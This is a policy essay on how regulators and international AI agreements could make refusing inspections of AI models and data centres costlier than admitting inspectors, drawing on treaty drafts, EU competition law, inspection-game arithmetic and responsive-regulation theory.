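A developer can also keep refusals out of an audit report by hiring an auditor who asks for very little access. A report with no refusals might then be due more to the auditor's timidity than to the developer's openness. To prevent this, someone other than the developer would have to list the minimum access required for each kind of audit, and the auditor would have to report whether it received each item.

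A disclaimer also works only if someone who reads it will act on it. The SEC generally won't accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor has disclaimed an opinion on them, so the company has a strong reason to produce the missing records. No American regulator yet has a comparable rule for AI models, so a company could release its newest model immediately after an auditor disclaimed an opinion on it.

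## Compute audits between states: what proposed AI agreements say about refusal

No treaty gives a state the right to inspect another state's AI data centres, so a government could turn foreign inspectors away today without breaching any obligation to them. Rules on refusing these inspections exist only in proposed agreements.

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Their descriptions of the dialogue and the channel do not mention inspections. Within days President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In November Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that some of the available ways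 to check an agreement are more developed than others, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing.

### What inspectors would check

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes banning any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for some leading models of mid-2025. Runs above 10^22 operations would need approval and monitoring.

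To enforce these limits, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in units of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building. Inspectors would then check three things:

- **Number and location.** They would compare the chips with a register that each government updates every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval.
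- **Continuity of knowledge.** Tamper-proof cameras and seals would show whether anyone had removed or rewired equipment between visits.
- **Use.** Inspectors would measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some declared jobs to see whether the results matched. Training requires much more traffic between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could permit one and effectively prevent the other.

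*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as feasible now, but labour-intensive and unable to monitor continuously. Scher and colleagues would therefore keep inspectors at the declared sites until technical monitoring is good enough to replace them.

### What a host would fear to reveal

An inspector inside a data centre might learn a company's model weights, training methods or customer data, or what a military is computing. The MIRI draft bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices. At sensitive sites, it allows for more automated checks and less access for foreigners. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that inspectors could look only at randomly chosen chips or racks, to check whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring.

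This kind of managed access does not help a host that wants to hide where its chips are. Other governments could use a register of data centres as a list of targets, and Scher and colleagues want chips kept in few places partly so that other governments could disable them more easily if a country broke the agreement. Iran made a similar complaint about reporting its uranium to countries that had bombed it.

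### Entry within 24 hours

Under Articles X and XI of the draft, a dispute over a suspicious site would go like this:

1. A member state reports its concern. The suspected state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days.
2. If that doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. The Council's initial members are the United States and China.
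3. The Council approves the inspection by consensus.
4. The host must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Until then, officials from a member state may search people and vehicles leaving the site.
5. The inspectors must be people whom both the host and the accuser have approved.

Once an inspection has begun, the MIRI draft is much stricter than the chemical weapons treaty, which gives a host up to 108 hours to grant access and exempts people and private cars from searches. A host would struggle to remove 10,000 chips in a day under observation, since they would fill more than a thousand heavy servers. The host could stop a training run and delete the records in minutes, but an undeclared cluster would break the agreement regardless of what it had been computing.

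Inspectors at an undeclared site would therefore only need to find out whether the chips were there, which suits managed access. According to Scher and colleagues, anyone inside a data centre can tell at once that it is one. The host could turn off every screen and inspectors could still see whether it held the chips.

### Can either power block an inspection of itself?

A suspected country on the Council can block an inspection of its own territory, because the Council needs consensus and nothing in the draft makes that country abstain. The United States could block an inspection in Nevada, and China could block one in Sichuan. The 24-hour limit wouldn't help, because it starts only when the Council calls the inspection, and the Council has no deadline for deciding. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as their model, excludes the accused country from the vote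 and requires a large majority to stop an inspection.

A host government can also obstruct inspections by refusing to approve inspectors. The agreement's technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors, which would help if governments agreed on the lists in advance. But the draft sets no minimum number of names and doesn't stop a government from withdrawing its approval, as Iran did with some of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors in 2023.

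Scher and colleagues justify the Council's design by arguing that no agreement could work without both countries, and that powerful states will join only if it serves their interests. A small Council can also change the rules quickly. They want to give each power the assurance it needs while "sacrificing the smallest amount of autonomy", and they expect both powers to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies. The draft forbids members from interfering with each other's satellites and gives both powers everything the technical body learns.

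These are good reasons to let either power veto changes to the rules, but weaker reasons to let it veto an inspection of its own territory, a case the commentary doesn't discuss. If the suspected power had to abstain, the other would decide alone. The draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, which would restrain a power that wanted to use them for harassment. It is unclear whether either government would sign such a rule.

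The consensus rule is less of a problem for inspections in other member states. The two powers could order one if they agreed, and the state being inspected would have no vote. But either power could protect an ally by refusing to agree.

At declared data centres, refusing inspectors can hurt the host, which needs their consent for some training runs. A run above 10^22 operations could begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved it in writing, so a developer that withheld its data would delay its own run. If the technical body could not verify what chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off. However, each Council member could veto the technical body's decisions, and could presumably do so to keep its own chips running.

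### Protective actions

If the Council finds a violation, Article XI lets it demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions". The suspected power could also block any of these measures.

Article XII lets a member state take protective actions without the Council's permission. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The state needs "credible evidence" that somebody is working, or is about to work, towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Except in emergencies, it must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have vetoes.

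So a power that could not get an inspection approved would have to choose between attacking and taking its own measures, such as sanctions. The draft also doesn't specify whether a refused inspection counts as credible evidence. It presumes that unauthorised AI development beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence, but contains no similar presumption about a building closed to inspectors.

Scher and colleagues reply that governments would defend themselves whatever the treaty said, and that clear rules make the threat more effective and harder to misuse. These rules would require an attacker to name its targets publicly and state what would end the operation. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The United States or China seems very unlikely to keep that promise after a strike on its own territory, so the threat is more believable against weaker countries.

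The precedents cited for protective actions include the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in June 2025. Inspectors had less access after both. This loss of access makes an attack a poor way to find out whether a building contains chips, though it matters less if the purpose is to destroy equipment.

### Backup checks when one fails

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware, including the MIRI draft. Seven provide for on-site inspectors and six for challenge inspections. The paper's own analysis goes only as far as the detection of a violation and leaves the response to later work.

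Some researchers try to make each inspection less critical. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification:

- security features built into chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things such as power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

Each layer, if complete, is meant to be enough to check compliance, so the system could work even if one layer were lost. If a host disabled the power sensors, for example, inspectors could still compare the network traffic with the jobs the host had declared.

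Layers of verification protect better against a faulty device or a dishonest technician than against a government that stops cooperating altogether, because one government decision can remove several layers at once. Inspectors can't install or maintain sensors and network devices in a building they can't enter, and a state that closes the building can also forbid its engineers to give interviews. That leaves intelligence, whistleblowers and any data the chips still report. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of the first two unclear, and note that the chip features still have unsolved technical problems.

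One paper suggests in a footnote that an agreement could treat refusal as a sign of a violation, or define it as a procedural violation. The procedural rule is safer because governments would have to establish only that the host had refused, without judging what the refusal meant. They badly misjudged that in Iraq.

### No inspection, no new chips

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international AI agency would check whether each country was following agreed safety rules. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a country that the agency had not found compliant. A country that refused inspection could not be found compliant, but it could regain its supply by letting inspectors in.

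The threat is strong because few firms can make these chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features, and three firms make the fast memory they need. Belfield adds that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive. A country that refused inspection would therefore fall further behind each year.

But a country's existing chips would keep working. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability by two thirds each year. An old stockpile may therefore become more dangerous even as it loses commercial value. Smuggling also weakens the threat. Scher and colleagues think 100,000 to 1 million H100s had probably already reached China illegally by late 2025.

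A supply cut also works only on countries that depend on the suppliers. China is already trying to reduce its dependence on American chips. The United States would be difficult to cut off for refusing inspectors, because its companies design most of the world's AI chips. Belfield thought an agency of American allies was more likely than one that included China. Such an agency could secure inspections in many countries, but it would leave out the rival whose data centres the United States most wants to check.

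### Chips that stop unless others renew their permission

In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues suggest building locks into all new AI chips so that the chips run only with continuing approval from several countries. Each licence could cover a fixed period, and if a country refused inspectors, the others could let its licences expire. Unlike a cut in supply, this would affect chips already installed.

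This means delay hurts the host, because its chips stop if nobody acts. It could also avoid the problem of consensus if every country must approve a renewal, because any one of them could then stop the chips. But if every country must approve a shutdown, the refusing country can keep them running. The main text of the MIRI draft has this weakness, since it gives the power to disable chips remotely to the Council, which acts by consensus.

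If any country could withhold a renewal, a government in a trade dispute might switch off chips that another country's banks and hospitals relied on, and claim that an inspection had been inadequate. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips. If the country refusing inspection were one of those parties, it would regain its veto. An agreement could instead give the decision to a group that excluded the inspected country, if that country trusted the group enough to install the locks.

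The locks would also have to withstand engineers working for a government that owns the chips and has them in its own buildings. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chip controls able to resist covert tampering by capable states would take two to five years to develop. A year later, they saw no significant progress. Owners of existing chips could decline a software update that added a lock, and a country that made its own chips could leave the locks out.

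### What outsiders can learn about a closed data centre

If inspectors can't get in, governments can still look for a data centre's power supply, cooling equipment and heat. The table compares Scher and colleagues' calculations of how quickly different clusters could reach the MIRI draft's training limit with Koopmanschap and Barten's assessments of how easily outsiders could spot them.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | How visible it is |
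|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Satellites can usually see its large cooling plant |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Its cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or hotel's |
| 100 | 4 months | It fits in a 12-metre container |

One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every facility in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. Concealment makes the search harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't think outsiders can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

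A cluster of 10,000 chips could reach the limit within the 36 hours allowed for acknowledging a complaint. The limit is deliberately low, and a run 100 times larger would take such a cluster about four months. Even so, a long argument in the Council might last longer than the training run.

Electricity records can reveal a large, steady load at a building that should not have one. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants also use power around the clock, and a government that refuses inspectors can tell its electricity companies to withhold the records.

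Sales records show who bought AI chips more reliably than where the chips are. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but the large data centres it had located held only 15% of the total. Some of the other 4.5 million belong to smaller known companies. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million may remain unaccounted for, which is enough to fill many secret data centres.

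This evidence is more useful for finding a hidden data centre than for working out what a known one is doing. If China closed a declared site to inspectors, they would already know its location and roughly how much power it used. They could tell from outside that the chips were busy, but not reliably whether the chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

An employee could tell other governments about a secret training run. The MIRI draft would forbid reprisals against whistleblowers, void contracts that stop people from reporting violations, and require members to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. An engineer's account could provide evidence that satellites can't, although other governments would struggle to confirm it without getting inside the facility. The engineer would also have to leave the country safely, and a government running a secret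 project would choose its staff partly for their loyalty.

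## How to make refusal cost more than inspection

Suppose an AI developer has broken a safety rule and inspectors ask to examine its model. Letting them in costs the developer the intrusion itself, meaning staff time, disrupted work and exposed secrets. It also risks the penalty for the violation. A developer that cares only about money will refuse if

R < I + p × V

where R is the expected cost of refusing, I is the cost of the intrusion, p is the chance that inspectors detect the violation, and V is the penalty for it.

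Suppose the intrusion costs a developer €20 million, the penalty for a violation is €900 million and the inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting one. Admitting them then costs a violator €830 million on average, so it will refuse if refusing costs less than that. An innocent developer has no violation to find, so it will refuse only if refusing costs less than €20 million.

If inspectors were certain to find the violation, a violator would have reason to refuse them whenever the penalty for refusal was lighter than the penalty for the violation. A lighter penalty can work when inspectors are less thorough. With a 50% chance of detection, refusal would need to cost just over €470 million. But violators have more reason to keep out better inspectors, so a regulator that improves its inspections without raising the penalty for refusal may get more refusals.

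Substitute evidence helps because it may still expose a violator who refuses inspection. If leaked records or whistleblowers would reveal the violation 30% of the time without an inspection, refusing already costs the violator €270 million on average, so the penalty for refusal has to add only €560 million.

### Two European caps

The European Commission's text of Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover, whether a developer breaks the Act's substantive rules or denies access to its model. For a developer with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million. An equal cap is better than a lower one for refusal, but it leaves little margin. In the example above, the Commission would have to be almost certain to impose more than 92% of the maximum. If the developer expected only a 50% chance of the maximum fine, refusing would cost it €450 million on average.

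Discovery may also lead to a recall of the model. If the recall cost the developer another €1 billion, admitting inspectors would cost it €1.73 billion on average, nearly twice the largest fine for refusal. To make refusal cost more, the Commission would then need to be able to restrict the model because of the refusal itself, and it is unclear whether the Act gives it that power.

EU competition law caps fines for obstruction at 1% of turnover and fines for the underlying violation at 10%. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the caps are €300 million and €3 billion. If both fines are set at the maximum, a company that can destroy the evidence should expect to pay less by doing so whenever inspectors would otherwise have more than a 10% chance of finding it.

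The EU's highest court recognised this problem in a case involving the energy company E.ON Energie. In May 2006, inspectors at the company in Munich locked the documents they had selected in a room overnight and put a plastic seal across the door. By morning the word "VOID" had appeared all over the seal, which meant that somebody had moved it. The company denied wrongdoing and suggested other causes, including a cleaning product and the seal's age. The European Commission fined it €38 million.

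In *E.ON Energie AG v European Commission* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a fine for a broken seal without evidence that anyone had entered the sealed room. The court reasoned that a broken seal was serious in itself because it cast doubt on the documents inside. It also reasoned that a company that removed evidence could escape a cartel fine of up to 10% of turnover, so the fine for breaking a seal had to be a deterrent. Yet E.ON's fine was 0.14% of its turnover, about one seventieth of that maximum.

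Later obstruction fines have not made refusal cost more than inspection. In 2024 the Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because, during an inspection, a senior employee deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024). The 1% cap also covers incomplete answers to formal questions. HSF Kramer's *EC first fine for incomplete reply to request for information* (2025) describes the first such fine in a competition investigation, against the French company Eurofield.

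Competition law also allows daily fines, which would be about €4.1 million for the €30 billion company. These fines would take almost 22 months to make up the €2.7 billion difference between the two caps, and they cannot recover deleted messages. The EU may narrow the gap, since MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that the Commission was planning to propose a revision of the law behind these powers.

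### How a cheap refusal weakens every other penalty

Mathematicians have studied inspections since the arms control debates of the 1960s. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes an inspection game as a two-player model of an inspector and an inspected party that may gain by breaking the rules. The aim is to find an inspection scheme that makes obeying the rules the better choice.

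In the simplest game, the inspector decides whether to inspect and the other player decides whether to violate. This game typically has a mixed equilibrium, according to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015). In such an equilibrium, each player chooses at random, with odds that leave the other unable to do better by changing strategy.

Violations are harder to deter when violators can refuse inspection. Suppose a violation brings a gain of 10, and a violator that inspectors catch loses the gain and receives a penalty of 90. Inspecting slightly more than 10% of the time is enough to make violation unprofitable. If the violator can instead refuse inspection for a penalty of 30 and keep its gain, it will always refuse, because it then loses 20 overall rather than 90. Inspectors must now try to inspect more than a third of the time to make violation unprofitable.

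### What a refusal proves

A heavy penalty for refusal is hard to defend if most of those who refuse are innocent. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 developers have broken the rules. If 80% of the violators and 20% of the innocent developers refuse inspection, that makes 80 violators and 180 innocent developers. A refusal raises the chance that a developer is a violator from 10% to about 31%. That is a good reason to investigate further, but more than two thirds of those who refuse are still innocent.

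Now suppose managed access reduces the refusal rate among innocent developers to 2%. Only 18 of them refuse, alongside the same 80 violators, so the chance that a refuser is a violator rises to about 82%.

Protecting secrets therefore lets legislators set a higher penalty and makes officials more willing to impose it, because it will fall on a tenth as many innocent developers. Managed access also reduces the harm an inspection does to the developer, so a smaller penalty is enough to make admitting inspectors the better choice.

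These percentages are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how common violations are. If only 1% of developers had broken the rules, a refusal would come from a violator just 29% of the time, even with managed access. Admitting inspectors should also reduce suspicion, even before they find anything, because about 2% of the developers that admit them in the second example are violators. The American and British governments failed to make that adjustment over Iraq in 2003.

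If managed access lets the host cover so much that inspectors can no longer answer their question, violators will let them in too. If only 40 of the 100 violators refused, the other 60 would undergo inspections that might not detect them.

Good managed access lets inspectors answer their question while revealing little else. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how experts built a detector that distinguished the two by the neutrons their warheads emitted, with little disruption to the host. The paper adds that there is no comparable measurement of whether an AI system will cause harm. Managed access should therefore be easier to design for compute audits than for model audits.

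The cost comparison also suggests starting with a modest penalty. In the first example, a penalty of €100 million would persuade an innocent developer to accept a €20 million intrusion, but a violator who stood to lose €830 million from inspection would still refuse. Most of those who refused would be violators, so the regulator could raise the penalty with more confidence. An innocent developer with an unusually valuable secret might also refuse, which is another reason to offer managed access first.

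### After detection, what?

A penalty deters refusal only if the refuser expects somebody to impose it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US arms control agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He developed the argument in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", warning that a violator would not be deterred if it thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

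*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts Iklé's distinction between restorative and punitive measures. A restorative measure only puts the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement. The violator therefore risks nothing by cheating, an attitude Iklé summarised as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Similarly, a party that refuses inspection and is only made to admit the inspectors a month later has gained a month, and has perhaps used it to clean up the site. A punitive measure leaves the violator worse off than if it had complied.

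Iklé doubted that governments would keep punishing a violator. He thought that people around the world would soon forget the violation, and that the injured government might not want to disrupt its other plans over something already done. Roberts adds that a violation of an agreement with many members may threaten only a few of them. Arab states cared little about North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states cared little about Iraq's.

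Roberts also describes how allies came to distrust American evidence of violations. Penalising the refusal itself would reduce this problem, though partial refusals are harder to prove than outright ones.

Much of the recent work on AI agreements doesn't address Iklé's question. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) deliberately leaves out enforcement. Baker and colleagues also separate verification from enforcement, as the IAEA does when it refers a case to governments. It makes sense for someone other than the inspectors to judge violations, but the agreement still has to specify how they will respond.

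Voting rules can make a severe penalty a much weaker deterrent. If five governments each have an 80% chance of voting to punish a refusal, and they decide independently, a majority will support punishment 94% of the time, but all five will do so only 33% of the time. If the sanction requires unanimity, a €1 billion penalty therefore has an expected cost to the refuser of only about €330 million. If the sanction instead took effect unless all five voted to stop it, it would almost always take effect. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) treats the choice of voting rule as a trade-off, since a coalition that acts more readily is more credible but may escalate by mistake.

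Carrying out the threat may also hurt the government that makes it. Cutting off chip exports, for instance, costs the exporting country sales. Schelling argues in *The Art of Commitment* that such a threat can still work if the target believes it. Pedestrians can stop a truck by walking in front of it, although a collision would be far worse for them. An automatic penalty, like the countdown to delisting Chinese companies, makes the threat easier to believe.

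### Speaking softly

The arithmetic so far assumes that every developer decides by weighing costs. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue that companies have mixed motives. Braithwaite had interviewed executives at drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes, and had seen managers pay for improvements even when they faced almost no legal risk. Ayres and Braithwaite say that most companies obey most laws simply because they are the law, but that some will exploit a regulator that relies only on persuasion.

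Relying mainly on punishment antagonises managers who wanted to comply and leads an industry to fight every request. It is also expensive, because a very punitive mining inspectorate "will spend more time in court than in mines".

Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend an enforcement pyramid, which is wide at the bottom because regulators should settle most cases there by persuasion. A regulator moves up to tougher measures if the company keeps resisting and comes back down when it cooperates. They call the ideal regulator a "benign big gun", with penalties so severe that it rarely needs them. The political scientist John Scholz had given similar advice earlier. He treated regulation as a repeated game, in which a regulator does well by cooperating first, punishing evasion promptly and forgiving quickly.

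The book's critics doubt that regulation works so neatly. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) argues that regulators must also consider their own resources, the wider institutions around them and whether their tools are working, and that escalating step by step may be a mistake where the risk is catastrophic. *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (Mascini, 2013) suggests that the pyramid appealed to officials partly because it justified their professional autonomy, although gradual escalation has often been difficult in practice. John Braithwaite's defenders can cite studies listed on his website, including a 2016 review of what deters corporate crime, though the list favours his view.

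These criticisms matter for AI because an official who has to make a new decision at every step can hesitate, or come under pressure from a company with many friends in government. Fixed deadlines limit that discretion. For catastrophic risks, officials also need permission to skip the milder steps when other evidence shows immediate danger.

### An illustrative ladder for a model audit

The first ladder assumes that a regulator's auditors have a legal right to examine a developer's model. No such law exists in this form, and the numbers are illustrative. Days are counted from the date the developer should have given access.

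| Trigger | Deadline for access | Who decides | Consequence | Appeal | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer misses the access date | Day 5 | Lead auditor | Recorded refusal; duty to preserve logs and weights | Technical referee rules within 3 days on any alternative the developer offers | Give access or the approved alternative |
| 2. No access by day 5 | Day 15 | Regulator | Public notice; no new model releases | Review panel, within 5 days | Releases resume when access starts |
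| 3. No access by day 15 | Day 45 | Automatic under the law | Daily fine of 5% of average daily turnover | Court; fines sit in a blocked account until it rules | Fines stop when access starts |
| 4. No access by day 45 | Day 90 | Automatic unless a court suspends it | No sales of the model and no internal use, except for safety work | Court must rule before day 45 if asked by day 30 | Restrictions end when auditors confirm access |
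| 5. No access by day 90 | None | Court, at the regulator's request | Further fine, up to the maximum for the suspected violation | Higher court | Full access ends the case, but the developer still pays |

For the developer with a €30 billion turnover, the daily fines would total about €123 million by day 45. That is enough to persuade most innocent developers to let inspectors in, but far less than the €830 million that doing so would cost the violator in the first example.

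The sales ban shifts the balance of costs against refusal. If the model earned half the company's revenue, the ban would cost about €41 million in sales each day. Fines and lost sales together would pass €830 million around day 61. The loss in profit would be smaller, because the company would also save the cost of serving customers. A determined violator might therefore hold out longer, and the fifth rung is meant for that developer.

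The ban on internal use covers models that a company never sells. It is harder to enforce than a sales ban, and the regulator would probably need power records or employees' reports to know whether the company had obeyed.

Auditors need deadlines too. Without them, they could keep a developer that had let them in under suspicion by leaving their work unfinished. The law might give them 30 days to finish after access starts, with an extension only if the referee agrees.

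### An illustrative ladder for a compute audit

The second ladder assumes an agreement among many states, with a technical agency that employs the inspectors. The host and the state that accused it have no vote on the response. This ladder is also an illustration, and no government has proposed it. Times are counted from when the inspectors give notice.

| Trigger | Deadline for access | Who decides | Consequence | Appeal | Way back |
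|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inspectors still outside after 24 hours | Hour 48 | Chief inspector | Report to all members; host must offer managed access | Neutral referee rules on the offer within 12 hours | Admit the team |
| 2. Still outside at hour 48 | Day 7 | Automatic unless three quarters of voting members stop it | Members stop shipping AI chips to the host | Three arbitrators, within 5 days | Shipments resume when the team confirms access |
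| 3. Still outside on day 7 | Day 30 | Automatic, with the same vote to stop it | Operating licences for chips at the closed site expire | Same arbitrators, before day 14 | New licences after the inspection |
| 4. Still outside on day 30 | Day 90 | Majority of voting members | No foreign computing power or servicing of chipmaking machines; host loses its vote | Arbitrators can narrow the measures within 14 days | Members lift measures as inspectors rebuild the chip inventory |
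| 5. Still outside on day 90 | None | Each member for itself | Members may suspend their own promises to the host | Arbitrators can award compensation for excessive measures | Promises resume 30 days after full access |

The third rung depends on the chip locks described earlier, which are still unproven. Without them, members would have to move straight to the fourth rung.

A large cluster could finish some forbidden training runs before even the second rung took effect. The ladder can't stop such a run, but it can discourage a government from starting one. If satellites, an employee or network records show that a dangerous run is under way, a majority of the voting members could start at the fourth rung.

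The ladder deliberately excludes force. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (Braithwaite, 2014) examines the criticism that some claims of responsive regulation become false when sanctions include violence. Iran is a good reason to take that criticism seriously, because a ladder depends on the refuser's ability to come back down, and a government that has been bombed may not believe it can. States would keep whatever right of self-defence they already have, but a refusal of access should not by itself authorise an attack.

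### False alarms

Even with good managed access, 18 of the 98 refusers in the earlier example are innocent. Some will have refused because a server broke or an auditor asked for too much. The first rung should resolve most of these cases, because it costs little and gives both sides a quick ruling on a specific offer. Fines held in a blocked account can go back to a developer that wins its appeal.

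The court has to rule before a ban starts because the developer can't recover lost sales if the ban proves wrongful. In the example, a 30-day ban would cost the developer about €1.2 billion in revenue. In the state ladder, an accuser that repeatedly demanded baseless inspections could lose the right to request them for a year.

### Moving away

A developer could move its staff or servers to a country with weaker rules. Moving would gain it little if the penalty applied to sales, because the regulator could still exclude the model from its own market.

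The developer might leave the EU market. If it had a turnover of €30 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, and a profit margin of 15%, it would earn €900 million a year there. A maximum AI Act fine would take all of that year's EU profit. A developer that expected such fines regularly would leave, and European inspectors would then have no power to inspect its model. Several large markets with similar rules would have more leverage than one.

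For compute audits, members would also have to stop chips from reaching countries outside the agreement. Otherwise companies could build their data centres there and rent the computing power back.

### Leaving the agreement

North Korea showed how a country can use a right to withdraw as a bargaining tool. An AI agreement could require a year's notice, much longer than the 90 days the ladder takes to reach its top rung. Penalties that began before the notice expired could stay in force, and chips delivered under the agreement could stay subject to inspection after the buyer left. None of this would physically stop a government from leaving, but leaving would not end the penalties for an earlier refusal.

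The burden of staying in an agreement also matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that can either restrain their AI development or advance in secret. Inspections must find violations often enough to deter cheating, but a country won't join if their burden exceeds what it gains from cooperation. Under some conditions, no level of inspection meets both requirements. Managed access widens the workable range by making each inspection less burdensome for the host.

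In the paper's main example, a secret advance stops being worthwhile once the chance of detecting it within 12 months reaches about 32%. Inspectors could therefore deter a calculating government without seeing everything. But a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time, so this level of inspection may give little protection against a reckless one.

Sudden withdrawal would be most dangerous if a government could switch all its chips to a forbidden project overnight. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that agreements based only on verification could become unstable if states thought this was plausible. Controls built into chips would slow the switch and give the other members time to respond.

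### States too powerful to punish

The objection about powerful states is the hardest to answer. The second, third and fourth rungs rely on control over a country's chips, which is weakest against the United States and China. If either country were outvoted, it could ignore the result.

The fifth rung still applies, because each rival can respond without anyone's permission. If the United States kept inspectors out, China could stop observing its own limits on training, and the United States could do the same if China refused access. Iklé thought deterrence required a willingness to respond this way and accept the "double sacrifice" of higher defence spending and more intense military competition.

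Whether the threat works depends on how much both countries fear an unrestricted race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the more both sides prefer mutual restraint to a race, the less certain each needs to be that the other is complying. But fear of a race also makes a country reluctant to carry out the threat, because resuming its own programme would increase the danger to itself. It might tolerate a refusal instead, and a rival that expected this would have little to lose by refusing.

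Smaller steps would be easier to believe. A country could raise its own training limit by a fixed amount for each month that inspectors were kept out, then lower it again once they got in. Companies may also press their government to open the site. In later work, Braithwaite proposes "networked escalation", in which a regulator too weak to confront a powerful company alone brings in others. Against a superpower, the regulator might bring in cloud customers, insurers and investors who refuse to deal with a data centre that is closed to inspectors. They couldn't force Washington or Beijing to admit anyone, but they could make the refusal expensive for people those governments listen to.
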